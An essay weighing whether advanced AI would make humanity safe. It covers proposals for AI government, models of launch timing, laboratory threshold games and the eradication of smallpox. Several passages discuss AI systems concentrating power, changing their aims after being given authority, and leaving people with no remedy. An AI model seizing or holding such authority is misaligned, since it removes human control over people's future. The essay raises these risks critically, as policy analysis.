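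A superhuman AI could forecast the effects of policies better than any government and propose better ones. Since it isn't human, it would have no nation or family to favour. A country that followed its advice would do so well that others would want to follow it. Developing such a system would be dangerous, but our current situation is dangerous too.

Some people accept that governance is the main obstacle to existential security and conclude that humanity should therefore build general AI faster. This argument is stronger when governments are worse.

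The weakest premise of the argument that advanced AI would bring safety is that a non-human ruler would be impartial. Whoever trains the system shapes its aims, and whoever controls the datacentre may be able to change them. Aguirre expects general AI to concentrate power in the companies that build it, in governments, or in the AI systems themselves. In every case, most people lose control over their future. Even a wise and benevolent system would leave them with no remedy if its aims later changed.

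Legitimacy is a separate difficulty. People often accept decisions they dislike because they had a say in them and can try to reverse them later. An AI government would have to earn the same acceptance from people who never chose it, including those in countries that played no part in building it. Amodei rejects even the much smaller step of handing economic policy to an AI, which he doesn't think governments will or should do, and he wants AI to assist judges rather than replace them. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that it is unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring.

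The handover would also require politicians who can't agree to give up their warheads to agree to give up their authority. If they refused, somebody would have to take it from them, and other nuclear powers would have strong reason to stop that by force.

### What extra intelligence buys

All of these arguments depend on what Amodei, borrowing from economics, calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and "constraints from humans", which include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

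Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, he thinks, intelligence will increasingly find ways around them, for example by improving the clinical trial system or developing science that makes trials less necessary. The economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress. On the blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that he sees human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints as "more binding" than Amodei does.

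A formula with invented numbers makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *C* be humanity's capability to protect itself and *G* the quality of its governance, with both equal to 1 today. Suppose that

safety = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*G*).

This is a compromise between the two earlier formulas, which defined safety as either the product of the two scores or the lower score. Safety today is 1. The table shows how safety changes as capability grows, first if governance stays the same and then if AI also improves governance, so that *G* equals the square root of *C*.

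| Capability *C* | Safety if *G* stays at 1 | Safety if *G* = √*C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.81 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18.2 |

If governance stays the same, a tenfold rise in capability raises safety to 1.82, and no amount of capability can raise it above 2. Doubling both capability and governance would raise it to 2. If governance keeps improving along with capability, safety can rise without limit.

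AI could also make governance worse through propaganda, surveillance or an arms race. If *C* rose to 10 while *G* fell to 0.5, safety would be 0.95, slightly lower than today.

The main question is therefore how AI will affect governance. Someone who thinks governments will go on much as before should expect large early gains from AI and then very little. Amodei's optimism about medicine is compatible with that view. Optimism about existential security requires a large rise in *G*, and he is least confident about that. He suggests that AI could help citizens find common ground, make courts fairer and improve public services, but calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and possibly unrealistic.

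### How long to wait

If AI would protect humanity from other hazards, each year without it leaves humanity exposed to them, which is the main argument for haste. A simple model can compare the risk of waiting with the benefit of making the AI safer first. Bostrom describes an earlier model of this type, and the version here also allows for AI that removes only part of the danger.

Suppose that hazards other than AI carry a background risk *m* of ending humanity each year. Launching a powerful AI in year *t* has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. Safety research reduces *p* at a rate *g* a year, so that *p* = *p*₀*e*^(−*gt*), where *p*₀ is the probability today. If the launch succeeds, the AI removes a share *f* of the background risk from then on. Humanity survives until some distant year *T* if it gets through the wait, the launch and the years afterwards. The probability of this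 is

*S* = *e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*) × *e*^(−(1−*f*)*m*(*T*−*t*)).

Taking logarithms gives

ln *S* = −*fmt* + ln(1 − *p*) − (1 − *f*)*mT*.

The last term is the same whenever the launch happens. Each extra year of waiting reduces ln *S* by *fm*, the background risk that the AI would have removed. It also makes the launch safer, which raises ln *S* by *gp*/(1 − *p*). This benefit shrinks as *p* falls, so survival is most likely when the cost and the benefit are equal:

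*p*/(1 − *p*) = *fm*/*g*.

If the left side is already smaller than the right, waiting only makes things worse.

Suppose the background risk is 0.2% a year, the launch risk starts at 10%, and research reduces it by 10% a year. If the AI would remove all of the background risk, the best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to just under 2%, which takes about 16 years. If the AI would remove only a tenth of it, the launch should wait until *p* is about 0.2%, which takes about 39 years. The chance of surviving the next 100 years is then:

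| Share of background risk removed | Launch now | Launch after 16 years | Launch after 39 years | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| One tenth | 75.2% | 81.6% | 82.7% | 81.9% |

If AI can do little about the other dangers (*f* is small), launching it after 16 years is no better than leaving it unbuilt for the century, and even the best launch date barely helps. The governance claim describes this case, since it holds that wars and pandemics threaten humanity mainly because governments don't cooperate, and that AI can't make them cooperate.

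But bad governance also raises *m*. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait is about one year if AI would remove all of that risk and 23 years if it would remove a tenth. Someone who thinks governments are failing badly therefore has a strong reason to hurry if they also think AI could fix the failure, but should still be patient if they doubt it.

The model is too simple to determine a launch date. It assumes that the background risk stays constant, although new weapons could raise it, and that one decision-maker controls the launch. It also assumes that people use any delay to make AI safer. If safety research reduced the launch risk by only 1% a year, and AI would remove all the background risk, the condition would favour an immediate launch because waiting would reduce the launch risk so little.

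### The interests of people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues for less delay in developing superintelligence because he considers only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. That condition is mostly ageing and disease, which account for most of the roughly 170,000 deaths each day.

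In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, their death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

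Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety improves. His formula for the best launch date is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are people's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a launch risk that starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, as in the survival model, the formula recommends launching at once instead of waiting 16 years. Waiting begins to pay only if the risk starts above about 19%, and even a starting risk of 50% justifies a wait of less than ten years. This is because the model's 40 years of remaining life imply a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than ten times the background risk of extinction in the earlier example.

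He does see a use for a short pause once a system is ready to launch. Developers can then test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the following months. In many versions of his model, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before launching it fully.

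Even this plan depends on governance. Bostrom notes that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse another when it was needed. Governments might exempt their armed forces or continue development in secret, and the system for enforcing a ban could make the world more totalitarian. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

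In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds this disclaimer much too convenient. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the importance of the vast number of people who might live in the future, but the 2026 paper leaves them out. Häggström worries that readers will take its conclusions as advice, while Bostrom can answer any criticism by saying that he only worked out what one perspective implies. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom does say that other important factors would affect the best date. He had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but set that aside for future work that "might never get done".

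Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that is certain to kill 96% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each would therefore also be acceptable under the simplest model.

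Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would require agreement from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone built superintelligence. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader on the forum LessWrong makes a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, in which a social planner rather than the patient decides whether to operate.

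Bostrom's supporters could reply that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay. This objection is serious, but a delay leaves people with dangers they already face, while launching advanced AI imposes a new one on everybody. A vote would at least let the dying and everyone else be heard, but no existing institution could hold one worldwide.

Bostrom's result has little bearing on whether AI would bring existential security, even if one accepts his ethics, because nearly all of the benefit in his model comes from curing ageing. Ageing is a clear case of a capability bottleneck, since nobody yet knows how to stop it, but curing it would not make nuclear war any less likely.

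### Tools instead of general AI

Aguirre thinks humanity can have most of the benefits without building general AI. He wants to prevent AI systems from combining great autonomy, generality and capability. A system with only one of these features is usually manageable, like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go superbly and does nothing else. A system with two needs much more care. He calls any system without all three "Tool AI", a category that includes many systems broader than narrow AI.

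How much humanity would lose without advanced AI depends on which benefits it hopes for. Narrow tools can already help make protection cheaper. One such tool, the protein program AlphaFold, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a general language model. But Amodei's tenfold speed-up needs more than narrow tools. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs the people or robots carrying them out, and he says the most common misunderstanding of his view is to think of AI as a tool for analysing data.

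Advising governments and mediating between them takes broad knowledge of politics and language, but not autonomy or superhuman ability, so Aguirre's tools could do much of this work. AI could eliminate coordination problems through competence alone only if it were general and probably far above human level. Replacing politics with AI would also require people to give the system authority to act, which Aguirre wants to prevent. The two arguments that AI would remove the governance bottleneck therefore depend on the most dangerous kind of AI.

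Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer with tools alone, and calls this "a real cost". He still favours waiting, because humanity can build general AI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. This understates the loss, since about a billion people would die during a 16-year wait at 170,000 deaths a day. The number an earlier launch would have saved depends on how soon AI could cure ageing and disease, and on whether the launch went well.

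Aguirre's plan also requires a lot from governments. He thinks tools about as powerful as the best systems at the time he wrote are probably manageable "if there is will and coordination to do so". These tools could still help people make chemical weapons, commit convincing frauds or manipulate voters, so someone would have to restrict access to the most dangerous ones. Preventing anyone from building general AI is harder still, because a single country or company could undo everyone else's caution. Aguirre proposes limits on computing power, with security mechanisms built into chips to help enforce them. Rival governments would have to agree on those limits and let each other inspect their datacentres.

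## Laboratory experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

In a laboratory, researchers can vary what people know about a danger separately from the rules they act under, which nobody can do with real governments. The experiments are usually games played for real money. Players pay into a common account, and if the group misses a target, they lose most of what they have left.

The best-known version comes from Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008). Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player pays €0, €2 or €4 into the account. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps whatever they haven't paid in. If it falls short, they risk losing all of it. Milinski's team tried three different chances of loss, with ten groups each:

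| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player's money if all pay €20 | Average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Some of these failures weren't mistakes. At a 10% chance of loss, a group did better on average by keeping its money and taking the risk, and at 50% it made no difference. The troubling result is that only about half of the groups facing a 90% chance avoided the loss, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* also reports. The players knew the target and the odds, and paying would have left them with five times as much money on average. But they couldn't talk to each other, so nobody could be sure that the others would pay enough to make their own payments worthwhile.

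### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Real negotiators can talk, but they often don't know the target. For example, nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere can hold before a large ice sheet collapses. Not knowing the point at which a hazard becomes catastrophic is called threshold uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared it with uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be.

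The experimenters put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and another €20 that they couldn't spend but could lose. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned every member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, but none was binding.

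Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For the others, a spinning wheel determined one or both after everyone had paid. The wheel could set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips and the loss anywhere from €10 to €20.

| What the players didn't know | Average chips bought by the group | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
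| Nothing | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 156 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and each of the two failures came from a single player who bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, none of 20 groups did. Four bought enough chips to have some chance of avoiding it, at best 20%, but all four lost on the spin of the wheel. Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference.

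The payoffs explain why. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips saves €5 but brings on the catastrophe and loses €15, so it is in that player's own interest to buy all 15. If nobody else buys any, one player can't reach 150 alone and should buy none either. Both outcomes are stable, but everyone prefers the first, which leaves each player with €32.50 rather than €16. This is a coordination game, in which the players only have to reassure each other that they will contribute, and pledges can do that.

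When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip was likely to decide the outcome. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 on average to each player. The usual €0.05 brought that to €0.20, but an expensive chip cost €1. These are the payoffs of the ten-country example, and economists call such a game a prisoners' dilemma. If everyone bought 20 chips, the group would be safe and each player would end with €30. But a player who then held back the ten expensive chips would save €10 and lose only €2 on average.

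Uncertainty about the loss doesn't change the game in this way, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than a player could save by not paying.

When players knew the threshold, most proposed exactly 150 chips. When it was uncertain, they proposed about 167 on average and pledged slightly more than the other groups, but bought only about half of what they had pledged. Many said afterwards that they had made their proposals to get others to contribute.

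In this game, the strong claim that more intelligence would barely improve safety is false. The players had the same money and rules, but learning a single number raised their successes from 0 to 18 out of 20. Knowing the number made it in each player's interest to cooperate, even though protection was no cheaper.

### How precise the knowledge has to be

Scientists may never find the exact threshold for a real hazard, so it matters whether a rough estimate would be enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students play the same game with wider or narrower ranges of possible thresholds, keeping the average threshold at 150 chips.

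Their model predicts a sharp dividing line. Suppose that everyone else is buying enough chips to make the group completely safe. A player will do the same only if an expensive chip is worth at least its price. Let *X* be the loss from a catastrophe, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* the small benefit that every chip brings. If the possible thresholds cover a range *R*, then each chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*, and the player keeps paying if

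*X*/*R* + *b* ≥ *c*, or equivalently *R* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*).

With the numbers in the game, the line falls at 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Possible thresholds | Average value of an extra chip to its buyer | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decisive if the group is one short | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
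| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The figure "4 of 10" understates how well the groups with the narrowest range did, since the other six had at least a 30% chance of escape. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) puts the average chance of escape at 75%, compared with 85% for a known threshold. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they appear to come from the same groups. If so, they are not a second demonstration that cooperation collapses.

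Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 didn't make a single group safe, but narrowing it further to 10 changed the outcome. Climate research could therefore have almost no effect on cooperation for decades and then suddenly have a large one. It could also end just before it had reduced uncertainty enough to have that effect.

Cheaper protection could also give players reason to cooperate. By the same formula, if the expensive chips cost €0.20 instead of €1, players would have reason to cooperate even when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test this, but the calculation suggests that an invention that makes protection cheaper could sometimes make up for poor knowledge of the threshold.

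### Warnings that arrive halfway

Countries learn about a threshold while they are already spending money to avoid it, or failing to, and games with several rounds come closer to this situation. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) describes a ten-round game with 300 students. Players could make non-binding proposals, and they lost 90% of their remaining money if their group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Every group that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. Groups did worse when it could be anywhere from €0 to €240, and worst when they didn't know how likely each value was. In one version, the researchers created these unknown odds by having a student in another room distribute 50 balls over a sheet of paper without knowing what they were for.

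Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 participants from the University of Western Australia play in groups of six, with $40 each. Some groups began with a threshold range of $0 to $240 and unexpectedly received a narrower range before the sixth round.

| What the group knew in rounds 6 to 10 | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
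| Threshold is $120 (known from the start) | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 (no warning) | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 (vague warning) | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 (precise warning) | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The vague warning had no significant effect. The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but the evidence that it prevented catastrophes is weaker. With only ten groups of each kind, a difference between seven successes and three could easily be due to chance.

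The groups without a warning cooperated better than their success rate suggests. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a single planner in control of all six players' money would have paid only about $107, because protection against every possible threshold would have cost the whole $240. The planner would have had a 44% chance of success, and the real groups averaged 42%. Most of the damage in this version therefore came from the high cost of protection when the threshold was unknown, not from free-riding.

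After the precise warning, complete safety cost only $132, or $22 per player, and a planner would have paid it. Most groups aimed for about $120, which left a 50% chance of catastrophe, and only two of the ten reached $132. Better knowledge had made safety achievable, but the players' separate incentives kept most groups from paying the last $2 per player.

People may also learn from a warning that the danger is closer than they thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 online participants in groups of five. Each participant started with 40 tokens. Some groups first heard that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

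These warnings sharply increased payments. Every group that received the more precise warning paid at least 100 tokens, the threshold it had originally expected, compared with 80% of groups that received no warning. But only 36% of the groups given the more precise warning reached 150, the new expected threshold, compared with 28% of those given the less precise warning and 28% of those that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start. Lack of time was part of the reason. A group could pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had paid 50 before then could reach 150 only if every player paid the maximum in every remaining round.

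Knowing the threshold in advance helped groups less when it was more expensive to reach. All groups with a known threshold of 100 reached it, but only 64% of those with a known threshold of 150 did. Paying an equal share leaves each player with 20 tokens when the threshold is 100, but only 10 when it is 150, which is not much more than the 4 they would keep by paying nothing and suffering the catastrophe.

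### Changing the rules

Other experiments keep the players' knowledge the same and change how they make decisions. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave 240 students the €120 target with a 50% chance of loss. The computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups it took the same amount from everyone. In the other half it took €12 from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, leaving the rich with €40 each and the poor with €28. Some groups could then announce how much they intended to pay.

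| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Success tripled among the unequal groups, though the samples are again small enough that this could be luck. Inequality added a conflict over who should pay to the coordination problem. If everyone paid €2 a round from then on, a rich player would end with €26 and a poor one with €14. The poor could expect the same €14 on average by paying nothing more and risking the catastrophe, so they gained from cooperating only if the rich paid more.

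In successful groups, the rich started doing so early, and by the end rich and poor players had each paid about €20. In failing groups, the poor had paid about €18 each and the rich only €13. Afterwards, 90% of poor players but only 62% of rich players agreed that the rich should contribute more.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes another game in which communication helped, by keeping willing players from giving up when the group fell behind. Communication had no effect on committed free riders. This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's results, where pledges did little for groups with an uncertain threshold. Communication is most useful to people who want to keep their word if others do.

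A binding rule can also restrain people who don't want to cooperate. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested such a rule in a game where the catastrophe fell on later groups. Groups of five took turns drawing from a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance of another.

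About 68% of players took no more than their fair share of ten units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full when it arrived, and no pool was still full for a fourth group. In another version, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median vote. All 20 pools in that version survived until the game ended.

Voting could preserve the pool in most groups even if no player became less selfish. Suppose that each player has a 68% chance of choosing ten units and otherwise chooses 20. Without a vote, one player choosing 20 is enough to ruin the pool, so a group preserves it with a probability of 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With a vote, three of the five players choosing ten is enough, and the probability rises to 81%. The share of players choosing ten also rose under voting, to 88%, which by the same calculation gives almost 99%.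 Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured people who cared about later groups but feared that others would empty the pool anyway.

Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three of the five players instead of all five. Hauser and colleagues also ran simulations using the players' real decisions, in which 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting and only 1.5% under partial voting.

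*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports an experiment with 415 online participants that varied whether groups voted and whether they knew the exact limit on what they could take. The pool refilled if a group took no more than 40 units. Some groups knew this, while others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. Voting sustained the pool in both cases. Without a vote, groups often exhausted it, and knowing the exact limit made little difference.

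A difference in who bears the loss can explain why this result seems to contradict Barrett and Dannenberg. In the poker chip game, players who crossed the threshold lost their own money, so knowing where it was gave them a selfish reason to stay on the safe side. In the pool game, only later groups suffered, so a selfish player had no reason to respect the limit even when they knew exactly where it was. Better knowledge may therefore help least with dangers that fall mainly on future generations.

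The evidence about voting under uncertainty is weaker, however, because Balmford and colleagues kept the true limit at 40 even for groups that thought it might be 30. Groups that voted to take 40 units always survived, although as far as they knew they were running a serious risk. The experiment shows that a vote can restrain greed, but not that it makes people cautious enough about an unknown limit.

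### From students to states

Tavoni and colleagues warn against extrapolating too far from their results, and laboratory games differ greatly from climate negotiations. Participants in the Australian experiment took home only about $20 on average, and Balmford and colleagues offered a bonus of at most $1. The games also leave out most of the domestic conflict over a costly treaty, because each player decides alone, while a government has to face the voters and industries that lose from the treaty.

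Some differences could make states more cooperative than students. Diplomats meet for decades, care about their countries' reputations, and can link one agreement to another. Students in these games were anonymous and mostly couldn't punish anyone who broke a pledge. Their complete failure when thresholds were uncertain therefore doesn't mean that every climate treaty will fail. The experiments can still show cause and effect. When researchers changed only what players knew about the threshold, behaviour changed roughly as the theory predicted, which gives some reason to expect the same incentives to affect governments.

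How precisely players must know the threshold in order to cooperate depends on the size of the loss, so the precision needed in the experiment doesn't carry over to real hazards. According to the model, if a catastrophe had cost each of Barrett and Dannenberg's players €95 instead of €15, they could have cooperated even knowing only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. An existential catastrophe would be a much greater loss relative to the cost of preventing it, so states might tolerate more uncertainty than the students did. But they would have to weigh the whole loss, including the part that falls after their current leaders have left office.

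Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets have a tipping point somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a wide range that extends 22% either side of its midpoint. In the Australian experiment, a warning accurate to within 10% helped somewhat, but one accurate to within 30% did not. In the poker chip game, even a warning accurate to within 7% was too vague.

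Better climate models, including ones built with AI, might narrow the range. But the surest way to locate a tipping point is to get closer to it, by which time it may be too late to stop. Warning signs can also be false alarms or fail to appear. Greater intelligence could make better use of the available data, but it could not guarantee a clear signal in time.

The threshold results also apply more directly to climate change than to the other hazards, because emissions from many countries add up towards a tipping point, whereas a nuclear war could begin with one government's decision. Binding rules could help with a wider range of dangers, but states have no government above them to make a vote binding. Hauser and colleagues compare their partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing treaties so that joining is in each country's own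 interest, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer.

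## Historical cases in which a global danger was reduced

Governments have sometimes reduced a danger that threatened every country. The order of events can help show whether capability or governance had been the bottleneck, though most cases involve both.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The English physician Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox, a milder disease, protected people against it, and vaccination spread around the world. But natural outbreaks continued until 1977, when the last one occurred in Somalia, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

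For most of the 184 years between the first smallpox vaccination and the declaration of eradication, the vaccine wasn't good enough, so the delay was a smaller failure of governance than it looks. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson et al., 1988), the WHO's official history, reports that vaccination often failed in warm climates, because liquid vaccine lost its strength within days unless it was kept cold. Laboratories in France and the Dutch East Indies were making dried vaccine from the 1920s, but it was hard to produce, and manufacturers in several countries reached commercial scale only in the mid-1950s. Freeze-dried vaccine stayed potent for over a month in tropical heat. A properly funded campaign began in 1967, 171 years after the first vaccination but only about 12 years after the world had a vaccine suited to the countries that still needed one.

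Governance explains much of this shorter delay. The WHO's director-general proposed eradicating smallpox in 1953, but the United States thought it too expensive and complicated, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*. The WHO's governing assembly rejected the idea as unrealistic in 1955. The doubts were reasonable, since some countries still had smallpox after major vaccination drives, and *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes delegates asking why.

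Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed smallpox eradication again in 1958, and the World Health Assembly approved it unanimously the next year but didn't provide the money. Fenner and colleagues report an estimated cost of nearly $98 million, while the WHO's regular budget for 1960 included about $111,000 for it. The United States preferred its own project, a WHO campaign against malaria. It began to support smallpox eradication in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging its reputation in poorer countries. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) describes smallpox eradication as a relatively cheap and uncontroversial way for President Lyndon Johnson to show commitment to international cooperation. The assembly then voted $2.4 million a year. When the new campaign began in January 1967, 31 countries still had endemic smallpox, with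 10 to 15 million cases a year. The campaign recorded the last natural case less than 11 years later.

Free-riding is a poor explanation for the American delay. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates in *Smallpox Eradication* that the United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to protect itself from smallpox and eventually contributed $32 million to ending it. About two years of savings from eradication would cover the whole contribution. Rivalry with the Soviet Union and doubts that eradication was possible seem to have mattered more.

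Once the campaign had money, several improvements contributed to its success, and they helped in different places.

Freeze-dried smallpox vaccine made reliable protection possible in the tropics, but someone had to check that it worked. Fenner and colleagues report that of the 59 laboratories that replied to a WHO survey of producers in 1967, only 31 said their last three batches had all met the potency standard, and only 16 said the same for heat resistance. Some countries had been reporting that they vaccinated half their population every year, yet smallpox continued as before. Part of the new vaccine's success was therefore due to an institution that tested it.

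The bifurcated needle was a small piece of steel with two prongs that held a droplet of vaccine between them. Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories, an American drug company, invented it, and Wyeth waived its royalties for the WHO. The smallpox campaign adopted the needle in 1968, three years after the patent. It cost half a cent and used a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and even people who couldn't read could easily learn to use it. The campaign also had jet injectors, which could vaccinate more than 1,000 people an hour. But gathering the crowds took so long that two vaccinators with injectors vaccinated about as many people in a day as three with needles.

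The vaccine and needle together are good evidence against the strong claim that extra intelligence barely improves safety. Fenner and colleagues say these tools sharply reduced smallpox even in countries that couldn't run fully satisfactory programmes. By the end of 1971, all but three countries in eastern and southern Africa were free of the disease.

Mass vaccination alone wasn't enough to stop smallpox in the most crowded parts of Asia. In India, Indonesia and Pakistan, the disease kept spreading even though more than three-quarters of people already had some immunity. Surveillance and containment, often called ring vaccination, finally stopped it there. Health workers looked for every case, isolated the patient, and vaccinated the patient's contacts and neighbours. This was practical because smallpox spread slowly and mostly between people in close contact. Successive cases were about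 two weeks apart, so an unbroken chain of infection produced at least 25 cases a year, and a country with 500 cases a year had at most 20 chains to break. Fenner and colleagues judge that mass vaccination alone would probably have been enough in South America and most of Africa, but not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan.

The English city of Leicester had used a system similar to containment in the nineteenth century, and Zhdanov's report had recommended containment in 1958. In 1968 the Indian doctor A. R. Rao used it to stop transmission in the state of Tamil Nadu, but he couldn't persuade other Indian states to copy him. India didn't adopt it nationally until 1973, and stopped transmission in 1975. National adoption came five years after Rao's success, even though it required no treaty.

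The superpowers cooperated to supply the smallpox campaign. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and the United States provided much of the money and many of the experts. The WHO brought them together, although its only power over governments was persuasion. Manela describes how Donald Henderson, the American who ran the programme, dealt privately with quality problems in Soviet vaccine to avoid embarrassing Moscow. Even with this cooperation, Fenner and colleagues say, donated vaccine was always in short supply, and success remained uncertain until the end.

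Historians disagree about how much credit the 1967 smallpox campaign deserves. Bhattacharya and Campani point out that its leaders wrote the official history, and argue that progress between 1958 and 1967 kept the international effort alive. Vaccine supply figures give their argument some support. Between 1961 and 1966 the Soviet Union sent about 700 million doses directly to Afghanistan, Burma, India and other countries, far more than passed through the WHO.

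The WHO also backed a campaign against malaria, which had far more money in its early years than the smallpox campaign. The malaria campaign failed largely because mosquitoes developed resistance to the insecticide DDT. Smallpox had no animal host, and its rash made cases easy to find. People have tried to eradicate seven human diseases and have succeeded only with smallpox. Better institutions could eradicate smallpox once the tools were good enough, but they couldn't make up for the lack of such tools against malaria.

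### The ozone layer

The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, and to clean microchips.

Governments acted quickly on CFCs in aerosol sprays, which were easy to replace because pump sprays already existed and cost little. The United States legislated in 1977 to ban this use, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries followed in 1978. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to freeze other uses, industry blocked it. Some manufacturers had begun looking for substitutes, but they stopped around 1981 because they estimated that these would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no regulation was in sight that would require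 them.

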